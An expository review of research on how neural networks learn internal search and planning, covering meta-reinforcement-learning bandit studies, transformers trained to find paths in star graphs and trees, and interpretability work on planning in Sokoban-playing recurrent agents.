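A two-armed bandit is a game with two levers, called arms. Suppose each arm pays one coin with an unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the player gets 100 pulls. Some simple strategies earn the following amounts on average.

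| Strategy | Coins from 100 pulls |
|---|---|
| Pull at random | 50 |
| Repeat an arm that just paid, otherwise switch | 59 |
| Try each arm six times, then keep to the one that paid more | 62.6 |
| Always pull the better arm, which requires knowing it in advance | 66.7 |

To repeat a choice that just paid out, the network must remember one result and act on it. It needs both parts, so there may be a plateau like the one calculated earlier for two dependent parts, but even weak versions of the rule help. A network that follows the rule on a tenth of its pulls, and otherwise picks at random, gains about 0.8 coins.

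A player who remembers more than the last pull can do better than one who switches arms after every failure. If one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, the player who switches after every failure keeps leaving the good arm and earns about 82 coins per 100 pulls. A player who counts results over many pulls gets closer to 90.

Counting still isn't enough to decide when to explore. Suppose one arm is known to pay 60% of the time and the other is untried. The best estimate for the untried arm is 50%, so a player who always pulls the arm with the highest estimate never tries it. Trying it once costs 0.1 coins on average. But half the time it pays, which raises its estimate to 67%, and switching to it then gains about 0.067 coins on every later pull. With 100 pulls left, trying the arm gains about 3.2 coins on average, but with three left it loses money.

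Exploration therefore helps only if the network already uses what it finds. This needn't block training, because an untrained network picks arms roughly at random, so it explores by accident. Training can first teach it to use the results and later refine which arms it tries.

### Networks trained only on reward

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tested this approach in *RL²*. They trained recurrent networks on thousands of random tasks without showing them how to explore. They kept the hidden state throughout each task and reset it before the next. The training objective was the total reward over all attempts at a task, so early exploration could lead to more reward later.

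On bandit problems, they compared the networks with a greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best record, and with the Gittins index, which closely approximates optimal play.

| Task | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

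The networks nearly matched the index except on the longest task with the most arms. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices on that task, and it performed as well as the index. This is a clear case of a reachability problem, because the network could represent the better strategy but hadn't learned it from reward.

They also tested networks in small 3D mazes, with two attempts at each maze. On new mazes, successful runs took an average of 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so the networks were using what they had found. But sometimes a network failed to retain the target's location and explored again. Results also varied greatly with the random starting weights.

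In the same month, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) published similar experiments in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trained a network with 48 hidden units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. With its weights frozen, the network beat two standard exploration algorithms on new bandits, but not the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, the network did no better than chance.

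In another of their tasks, getting information meant giving up immediate reward. One of ten arms paid 5 coins and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5. The network had five pulls, and it learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then go straight to the arm that paid 5.

That strategy earns 20.55 coins on average, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms in turn until one pays 5. But its first pull earns 0.85 coins less than pulling one of the ten at random. By a rough calculation, the eleventh arm is the better first pull once the network can act on three of its ten possible payouts. Two features of the training probably helped the network reach that point. Each payout had its own input, so the network could learn the meanings of the payouts one at a time. The researchers also rewarded unpredictable choices early in training,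 which would have made the network pull the eleventh arm before doing so was worthwhile.

A third experiment seemed to show planning. Action 1 usually led to state A and action 2 usually led to state B. One state gave a reward far more often than the other, and the better state varied between episodes. Sometimes action 2 led to A by chance and earned a reward. A learner that repeats rewarded actions would then choose action 2 again, but the network switched to action 1, which led to A more reliably.

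Neuroscientists usually take this pattern as a sign of planning with a world model, although Wang and colleagues warned that other interpretations were possible. For example, training could have stored the rule "after a reward in A, choose action 1", because the probabilities of the routes to A and B did not change between episodes. This heuristic produces the same behaviour without any prediction.

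### Copying whole learning histories

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced Algorithm Distillation, which gives the network much more help. They ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on thousands of tasks and saved each complete history, from the first clumsy attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because play improves over the course of a history, the transformer has to produce actions slightly better than the recent ones in its context to predict well.

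In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid, knowing only its own position. The trained transformer learned to find new goals by trial and error. Transformers trained only on expert play failed to explore or learn in most of the tasks. The context also had to be long enough to show improvement, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

The histories could skip stages. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode, the transformer learned new tasks from less experience than the original algorithm had needed. But learning becomes unstable when the histories are too sparse, according to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025).

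In the two 2016 projects, networks had to find a way of learning using reward alone, whereas Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on examples of every stage of getting better at a task. These examples show how behaviour improves, but training still has to build the transformer's internal machinery from random weights. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the parts of that machinery can form one by one.

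Theory covers only part of this process. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* gives explicit weights that let linear attention run two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. It also proves that training a transformer to mimic a teacher converges to such weights, but only when training starts close enough to them. In experiments on small random environments, the trained weights had the predicted structure.

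### Memorizing, recognizing and learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied when training produces a general learner. Their tasks used labelled images instead of rewards. They made each task by randomly scrambling a set of handwritten digit images and reassigning the labels. The transformer saw a series of labelled examples and had to label the next image.

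Transformers trained on few tasks memorized them and didn't improve as they were given more examples. Those trained on more tasks improved, but only on those tasks, which suggests that they were using the examples to recognize the task. Large enough transformers trained on at least 8,192 tasks could learn new ones. One transformer trained on digits was given 99 labelled pictures of clothing and classified the next with 62% accuracy, compared with 51% for a network trained on the same examples by gradient descent.

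The three kinds of behaviour came from separate training runs, so they aren't necessarily stages that one network passes through. Within a run on many tasks, the loss typically stayed almost flat for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the transformer memorized small biases in the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose.

Kirsch and colleagues found several ways to shorten the plateau:

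- Larger batches gave less noisy gradients, and the length of the plateau fell as a power of the batch size.
- The gradients were so small that a safety constant in the Adam optimizer stopped it from scaling them up. Reducing this constant more than halved the plateau.
- Using the same assignment of labels for part of every batch removed the plateau completely. The transformer could memorize that assignment first, and the loss then fell smoothly as it went on to general learning.

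The last result is good evidence that an easy, partly useful solution can lead to a general one, although Kirsch and colleagues couldn't explain how the transition happened. They also found that more tasks made the plateau longer, and some networks were still on it when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Diverse tasks therefore made general learning more useful to the transformer but also harder to reach. Arguments that search is useful on diverse tasks leave out that second effect.

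*In-Context Algebra* (2025) found a similar mixture of gradual and sudden learning in transformers that work out an unfamiliar algebra from examples. The transformers acquired separate skills in the same order in every run, with plateaus and drops in the loss between skills. For instance, they learned to copy a fact exactly before learning to copy it with its two terms reversed.

### Adapting or searching

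Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control became central to a 2020 debate about whether these networks are mesa-optimizers. A network that improves while its weights are frozen is adapting, but a controller can adapt without comparing options. One participant suggested that an agent choosing between two images might simply pick whichever had recently given more reward, and occasionally choose at random.

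A commenter in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an online discussion of this research, thought the results were roughly zero evidence of search. Any good policy for a bandit problem depends on past observations, so the commenter was not surprised that a trained network had such a policy.

Others in the debate argued that an internal learner could be worrying even if it didn't search, because, unlike a thermostat, it can adapt to new situations. They also described a continuum in which a weather model might learn that rain tends to follow rain, then that long rainy spells tend to last, and then that such patterns change over time. At some point it may be easier to learn a general way of adapting than to store every pattern. Each addition improves the forecasts, so this is a plausible gradual route to a learner, though the model never has to form and score candidate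 plans along the way.

### What recent studies found inside

More recent work has tested particular accounts of the algorithm. A network trained perfectly on bandit tasks would match an ideal learner that updates its beliefs by probability theory. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) looked for those beliefs in the internal states of trained networks and found a better match in networks with extra modules trained to make predictions. This is another case in which prediction supplies a part that training on reward develops less well.

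*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines transformers trained to name the best arm. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this training produces Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest. Shuffling the order of past results should not change such a sampler's choice probabilities. Its current probabilities should also equal its future ones, averaged over the futures it predicts.

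All three of the tested designs failed the shuffling test, and the two that could also predict rewards failed the averaging test. Yet their decisions could earn almost the same rewards as Thompson sampling. Good performance on bandits is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a network runs.

Fang and Rajan (2025) looked more directly for planning in *From Memories to Maps*. They gave a three-layer transformer a record of an exploratory walk through a new maze and trained it to name the best action from any position. Its behavior could easily pass for search. In open 5 × 5 grids, it performed almost perfectly with only one reward in the record, and in over 60% of tests it took shortcuts through places the walk had never visited.

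However, when the researchers blocked the transformer's attention to locations between its position and the goal, it still chose correctly. The internal evidence suggested that it placed both points on a map, calculated the angle between them and moved in that direction. It had something like a world model, but it used a formula to choose its direction.

Branching mazes required a different method. Of the 127 positions in the test maze, only the six on the way from the root to the reward required a move down a branch. The transformer seemed to work backwards from the reward through its record and mark the steps on that path. At a marked position it took the marked step, and elsewhere it moved up towards the root. This method does part of the planning before the transformer is asked for a move. But each position has only one parent, so tracing the path back doesn't involve comparing routes.

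Fang and Rajan analysed finished networks, so the order in which the parts of this method formed is unknown. Partial versions of it are useful, at least under their training, which scored each action separately. "Move up" is the right action at about 95% of positions, and each further mark corrects the action at another position. If they had trained the transformer only on reaching the reward, always moving up would have taken it to the root and earned no reward. Whether a partial version helps can therefore depend on whether training scores each action or only the outcome.

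## Transformers trained to find paths in graphs

In Fang and Rajan's branching mazes, the way training scored the network determined whether a partial method was useful. Experimenters can control whether a partial method is useful more directly by having the network find paths in graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. The network gets a list of edges in random order, a start node and a goal node, and has to output the path or its next step. It can't memorize routes, because the experimenter gives the nodes new random names in every example. The experimenter also decides how far ahead the network has to look and whether any shortcut gives the right answer. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses star-shaped graphs for these reasons in its tests of planning without written steps.

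In these experiments, some transformers learned to find paths almost perfectly, while others learned a simple heuristic and stayed at chance on the one step that needed planning.

### A star graph with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task with a single decision. Several arms extend from a central start node, and the network has to choose the one that ends at the goal. After that choice, each node has only one edge leading outwards. An easy solution is to trace the edges back from the goal to the centre and output that path in reverse.

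They trained networks on up to 200,000 of these graphs by next-token prediction, the standard method for training language models. During training, the network predicts each node of the path while seeing the correct earlier nodes, even those it would have got wrong. It can therefore predict every node after the first by looking up the edge that leaves the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

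On new graphs, the networks chose the first node no better than chance, which is 50% with two arms and 20% with five. This was true of small transformers, GPT-2 Large (pretrained on ordinary text), and Mamba (which has a different architecture). When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

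### How the heuristic removes the signal

Here the heuristic removes the training signal from the later nodes. It still leaves a lot to gain from search, because choosing the right arm would raise accuracy on graphs with five arms from 20% to 100%. In the earlier calculation, good heuristics weakened the incentive to search by leaving less to gain.

Predicting those nodes could have trained the network to trace a path back from the goal. Finding the node just before the goal takes one backward lookup, finding the node before that takes two, and so on. But once the network can predict all of them by following edges forwards, they produce almost no error and so almost no gradient. Only the first node still produces much error, and predicting it requires the whole chain of lookups.

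Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this remaining signal is all-or-nothing. One wrong lookup leads the chain to an arbitrary node, so the answer is no better than a guess. With C candidate operations for each of l lookups, there are C^l possible chains, or 100,000 for ten candidates and five lookups. They prove that learning from the first node alone takes exponential time under certain assumptions. Real networks may not meet those assumptions, since gradient descent can sometimes make hidden progress on such problems, as it did on sparse parity.

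Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, tested whether the heuristic itself interferes with learning. He trained networks to output only the first node, so that following edges forwards was of no use. None of them learned the task in 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. The heuristic therefore does harm because the network uses it to solve examples that could have taught it to trace backwards, and removing those examples altogether is just as harmful.

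### Restoring the signal

Bachmann and Nagarajan found two changes that helped. One was to train networks to output the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. Even networks trained from scratch could then solve the task, because finding each node took only one lookup. Reversing the path removes the need to plan, but the result shows that the lookups are easy to learn.

The other change kept the original order but replaced the earlier correct nodes with a meaningless token, so the network had to work out every node from the graph. Most networks trained this way couldn't fit the training data. On some of the easier graphs, though, networks learned to solve new examples, including the first node. Accuracy rose earlier for nodes near the goal than for nodes near the start, which suggests that the network built the backward chain one lookup at a time.

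*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that ordinary next-token prediction can also work if the training examples include easier versions of the problem. One method was to pick the target from anywhere on the arm instead of always using the end, and another was to train on graphs with arms of different lengths. Networks could still follow edges forwards under both methods, so preventing that heuristic was unnecessary.

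A simple calculation illustrates why varied lengths help. Suppose a graph has two arms, and a network traces some number of edges back from the goal, then guesses if it hasn't reached the first node.

| Edges traced back | First-node accuracy, all arms five edges long | First-node accuracy, arm lengths evenly spread from one to five edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
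| 3 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

When the training paths vary in length, each lookup improves accuracy by itself, but when they all have the same length, the first three lookups don't improve accuracy until the fourth is in place. The finished method is the same in both cases, so the training examples determine whether it has useful partial versions.

Frydenlund also found evidence that choosing between arms isn't the main difficulty. In one experiment, networks first had to write out the two ends of every arm in a set order. They learned which node to begin with but usually couldn't find the other end of its arm, which requires no choice, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The star graph may therefore be more a test of learning to chain lookups than of learning to compare options.

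Training the network to predict more than one node at once also restores the signal. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on graphs with two arms of five nodes each. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data the transformers had. Training them to predict one additional node raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples, even though they still output one node at a time when tested.

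To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a smaller star graph. In the solution, the first layer attends to the goal and the second looks up the node before it. Under next-token prediction, the first layer's gradient depends on what the second layer does with its output. The extra prediction gives the first layer a gradient that doesn't depend on the second, because the additional node is the goal and attending to it lowers the loss immediately. The first layer can then develop before the second layer can use its output, much as prediction training could give a network a world model before it starts to search.

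The benefit of predicting several tokens at once varies between tasks. On 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token prediction to 87% when the network predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it rose only from 60% to 65%. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), predicting four tokens at once failed on a star graph with five arms of length five, but a network trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear reached perfect accuracy.

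Whether a model learns to find paths also depends partly on chance. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested models that learn to fill in missing tokens in any order. Several types of model reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms, but only in some runs, while other runs stalled. Only filling in the path backwards from the goal gave a reliable signal, and not every run led to a model that used that order.

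### Reachable sets that grow with each layer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, presented at ICLR 2025, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used graphs that are more varied than the very simple star graphs, with paths that can branch and rejoin. Their transformers had to name only the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps a network has to search from the start to tell the right branch from the others.

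Random graphs were poor training data because a network rarely has to look more than a step or two ahead in them. Saparov and colleagues therefore built "balanced" graphs in which every look-ahead distance up to a maximum was equally common. They made the wrong branches at least as long as the right one, so that a network couldn't identify the right branch by its length. They also added extra nodes before the start and random connections, so that a network couldn't rely on counting the edges at each node.

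They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples of each kind and tested them on new graphs.

| Training graphs | Random graphs | Star graphs | Balanced, 4 steps | Balanced, 5 steps | Balanced, 12 steps | Balanced, 16 steps | Balanced, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, up to 20 steps | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
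| Balanced, up to 12 steps | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |

The network trained on random graphs did well on them but failed once it had to look five steps ahead. Beyond five steps, its accuracy rose with distance, probably because fewer long branches fit into a graph, so guesses succeed more often. The network trained on star graphs solved new ones perfectly, in contrast to Bachmann and Nagarajan's results. Frydenlund attributes successes like this to training on graphs of varied shapes and lengths, which include easier versions of the problem. These transformers could also use information from anywhere in the input, whereas standard language models can only look back at earlier tokens.

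To find out how the networks worked, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights and inputs and traced which changes affected the answer. For each node, the network seemed to store a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged overlapping sets. In the chain A→B→C→D→E, if A's set includes B and B's set includes C, a layer can add C to A's set. If C's set has meanwhile grown to include E, the next layer can add E to A's set. The distance covered can double with each layer, so a few layers can search a long way.

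This comes close to the definition of search used for A*. The network works out what each possible next node leads to and can then choose one that leads to the goal. The scoring is crude, since a node either leads to the goal or doesn't. Partial versions are also useful on balanced graphs, because a network that can merge sets over only two steps solves the examples that need at most two.

The researchers found an unbroken series of merges from start to goal in at least 92% of examples for the network trained on the full balanced set, and in at most 5% for an untrained network. But a network that makes these merges doesn't necessarily use them correctly. The network trained on random graphs answered only 26% of five-step examples correctly, although the researchers found the series in 88% of them.

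### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, with 236 million examples per run. Nearly all runs learned the task on the smallest graphs, but almost none did as the maximum approached 50 nodes.

More parameters didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers compared networks with between 0.9 million and 60.4 million parameters. The larger ones reached an early plateau sooner, but they didn't consistently need fewer examples to get past it. This suggests that the networks were large enough to represent the algorithm but had trouble finding it during training. But all of them were tiny by the standards of language models, so the result is weak evidence about what much larger networks can learn.

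Training the network to write out its search steps helped only partly. In one version, the network continued a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still got harder as graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers counted the extra computation per example. A second format, in which the network alternately picked a visited node and one of its unexplored neighbours, had similar problems.

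Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, have since proved that training can produce depth-first search written out as text. With suitably chosen examples, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps leads a two-layer transformer to a solution that works on unseen graphs. Much of the search takes place in the text, because at each step the network only has to choose an unvisited neighbour or back up. They also proved that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead internally, which is 2 steps for three layers and 9 for six. This second proof shows only that deeper networks can represent such lookahead, not that training produces it.

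### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a network that learned to trace paths backwards under ordinary next-token prediction. They trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 random trees with 16 nodes each. Given a tree's edges, its root and a goal at the end of a branch, the network had to output the path from root to goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

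The first layer copies the start node of each edge to the position of its end node, so that one position holds both. It also copies the goal to the position where the network will make its prediction. Each later layer can look up the parent of the current node, moving one level up the tree. A network with six layers can climb at most five edges from the goal.

The researchers tested this account by replacing one layer's attention output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the layer only supplied that node, the swap should make no difference. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

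For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at input positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and later joins them to the path from the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues disrupted the stored paths, performance hardly changed for goals up to five edges away but fell for more distant ones.

The last two layers add a simple heuristic that favours neighbours with further branches over dead ends. When the goal is too far away for the network's multi-step algorithm to reach, the network relies on this heuristic to guess.

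Tracing a path back through a tree, as in Fang and Rajan's branching mazes, isn't search in the A* sense. Still, the result helps explain the failure on star graphs. A tree can branch at any point along the path, so following edges forwards often isn't enough to predict the next node. Steps further from the goal take more backward lookups, which gives training a natural progression from easy to hard. Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced their star graphs with binary trees, and next-token prediction began to work as they added data or parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only the finished network, so they didn't establish whether its layers learned the easier steps first.

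### When a heuristic leads to search and when it displaces it

Looking up a single edge is a heuristic in both tasks. The network trained on trees combined lookups into a longer algorithm, whereas in the star graph task, a lookup in the other direction prevented that algorithm from forming. A heuristic can lead towards search if search can reuse it and some of its errors need only one more step to fix, but it prevents search from forming if it solves the examples from which the network would have learned those intermediate steps.

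The network's limits also matter. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. One method is to spread outwards from each node along its edges, which is similar to merging reachable sets. A heuristic that takes less computation is to guess that a path exists if both nodes have many edges. This often works on random graphs but fails when, for example, the two nodes are in separate, densely linked clusters.

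In a simplified transformer with L layers, the spreading method can provably cover distances of up to 3^L edges, or 9 for two layers. Early in training, the spreading method and the heuristic both grow stronger because both help with easy pairs. Later, training on unconnected pairs weakens the heuristic, because it wrongly predicts paths between them. Training on connected pairs more than 3^L edges apart strengthens it, because the network has no other way to get them right. If there are enough of these distant pairs, the network ends up relying mainly on the heuristic.

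Experiments with a standard two-layer transformer agreed with this. After training on random graphs with 20 nodes, it was almost perfect on similar graphs but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate chains. When Ye and colleagues removed training graphs with distances above 9, the transformer learned to handle the chains too. Examples that were too easy also caused problems. A one-layer network, which can cover three edges, learned only short distances if its training graphs contained no distances above two.

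Training examples therefore have to be hard enough to expose the heuristic's errors but easy enough that a partly built algorithm can fix some of them. This also limits the earlier argument that diverse tasks favour search. Diversity helps when it includes problems slightly harder than those the network can already solve, but a large share of much harder problems can strengthen the heuristics instead.

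Researchers disagree about how often ordinary text causes the same problem as star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a plot from the backstory it has just read, without learning to plan the backstory in advance. Frydenlund expects the problem to be much weaker in complex tasks, because small changes to the star-graph task made it learnable. Neither tested this on natural text.

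## Planning inside Sokoban agents and how it forms in training

The transformers in the graph experiments learned from correct paths, whereas Sokoban agents trained by reinforcement learning receive only rewards. Some of these agents still form plans that researchers can read and edit. Researchers have also traced part of this planning to particular weights, and checkpoints from early in training provide evidence of how it developed.

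In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In the version described here, the agent loses 0.1 points per move, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

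### An agent with no built-in planner

*An investigation of model-free planning* introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. A layer updates a square by combining the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using small sets of weights called kernels that are the same everywhere on the board. Each layer also gets a rough summary of the whole board.

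The three layers run in sequence three times before every move, with the same weights on each pass, and the memory carries over to the next move. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. It has no built-in structure for forming or comparing plans, but it learned faster than networks with built-in planning structure.

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million moves of training | After 1 billion |
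|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers and three passes | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM, whose memory doesn't follow the board's layout | 5% | 74% |
| I2A, built to simulate future moves | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC, built in the shape of a search tree | 1% | 57% |

### Thinking time and pacing

Experimenters can hold the agent still at the start of a level while its network runs for extra steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that six of these thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. The extra time seemed to help mainly by preventing hasty moves. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have that time.

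The agent also found extra time on its own by walking in circles. It often did this near the start of a level, without touching a box, even though every move lowered its score. When the researchers gave it six thinking steps, about 75% of the circles in the first five moves disappeared. When they retrained it with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced many of the circles with waiting, and the total time it spent circling and waiting stayed about the same.

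This pacing gives a small clue about the order of development. Circling lowers the agent's score, so training should have removed it unless the extra passes already improved the agent's later moves. The ability to use extra passes therefore probably developed before deliberate pacing or alongside it.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about this work by the research organisation FAR AI, already called the agent a mesa-optimizer. A commenter asked whether the agent used the extra time to search. The additional passes may just have extracted more complicated features from the board, as a deeper network would. Behaviour alone can't settle the question, because the agent would play better with extra time in either case.

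### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the memory of a separately trained DRC, which solved 97.3% of new levels. Besides their probes for box pushes, they trained others to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

The probes were scored with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the actual pushes and makes few false predictions. In the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Control probes on the raw board scored only about 0.4, even when their input also included the eight neighbouring squares.

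The plan is a map of arrows, each attached to a square. Bush and colleagues also tried to read it as a list of moves by training probes to predict the agent's action one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board.

They then held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, and found that its arrows became better predictions of its later actions. To test whether it was looking further ahead, they built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the box at the entrance onto the target there earned an immediate point but permanently blocked the corridor.

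The agent solved at least half of these levels without thinking time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to reach that rate when it was 14 squares long. The probes showed arrows growing back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's plan for the first box changed once the arrows reached the entrance. This answers the commenter's question fairly well, because although a network that was only extracting richer features might also improve with time, there would be no particular reason for its improvement to depend on the corridor's length.

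Bush and colleagues also changed the arrows directly. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They weakened the arrows on the short route, added one at the start of the long route, and counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Change to the network's memory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
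|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe's directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, using random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe's directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Similar changes could also improve the agent's play. In another set of corridor levels, it solved none without thinking time, but adding a single arrow that led into the corridor let it solve levels without the extra passes.

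The spread of the arrows looked like bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time until the two paths meet. Arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often for several boxes at once. When the researchers put a wall across a planned route, the agent found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched and sometimes kept its old plan. They suspected that the agent stops searching once a route is complete.

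### How the weights build a route

These observations came largely from looking at examples of plans as they formed. In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights of FAR AI's agent. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels, which hold the plan. In a "push right" channel, a high value at a square means a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

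They checked these labels by erasing the values a group of channels had stored from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

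The network builds a route in the following way:

1. Kernels that read the board switch on arrows next to boxes and targets.
2. Plan extension kernels copy each arrow to the next square in the same direction. Some copy it forward from a box and others backward from a target. Weaker kernels start a turn, so routes usually turn only when they can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing through them. The extension kernels also copy these negative values back along the route, which weakens it and lets an alternative take over.
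4. Where arrows on the same square point in different directions, each suppresses the others. The strongest soon switches the rest off, an arrangement called winner-takes-all.

Other channels then compute how the agent has to walk to make the pushes, and select its next move. Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect that move 99.7% of the time by changing the channels that feed directly into the output.

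The researchers tested the later steps separately. In one level, a route hit a wall and the network abandoned it. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the route and planned to push the box through the wall. In another level, a box had two equally good routes. Normally one route soon became inactive, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels connecting the competing directions.

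Training can reach different solutions from different random starting weights, but the four other agents examined, all of the same design, also had path channels and similar extension kernels. Most of them clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern too.

### A plan on a short corridor

In a simplified example, a corridor has seven squares in a row, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network starts with one arrow at the box and another beside the target, and each extension adds one arrow forward from the box's end and one backward from the target's end.

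| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | → | |
| After one extension | → | → | | | → | → | |
| After two extensions | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two chains meet after two extensions, while a chain from the box alone would need five. Each layer of the real network can add a square to a route, so the network can extend the route by several squares in one pass.

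Now suppose that square 4 is a wall, and that the box could also reach the target by a longer route that goes down from square 1. The forward chain gets as far as square 3 and meets a negative value. That value spreads back through squares 3 and 2 to the box, where it weakens the arrow pointing right. The arrow pointing down is now stronger, so it suppresses the right arrow and the agent pushes the box down.

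### How closely this matches a search

The extension kernels work as part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative values mark impossible pushes. But the researchers didn't find the network predicting the whole board several moves ahead, as a chess program would.

An arrow's strength works roughly as a score. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the winner-takes-all kernels use it to select a direction. These kernels are the clearest match for a selection mechanism. The evaluator is harder to separate from the world model because the same extension kernels carry both the route and its score.

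The training reward includes a penalty for each move, so a long route should score lower than a short one, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that an arrow's strength reflects the length of its route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first and then suppresses the longer one.

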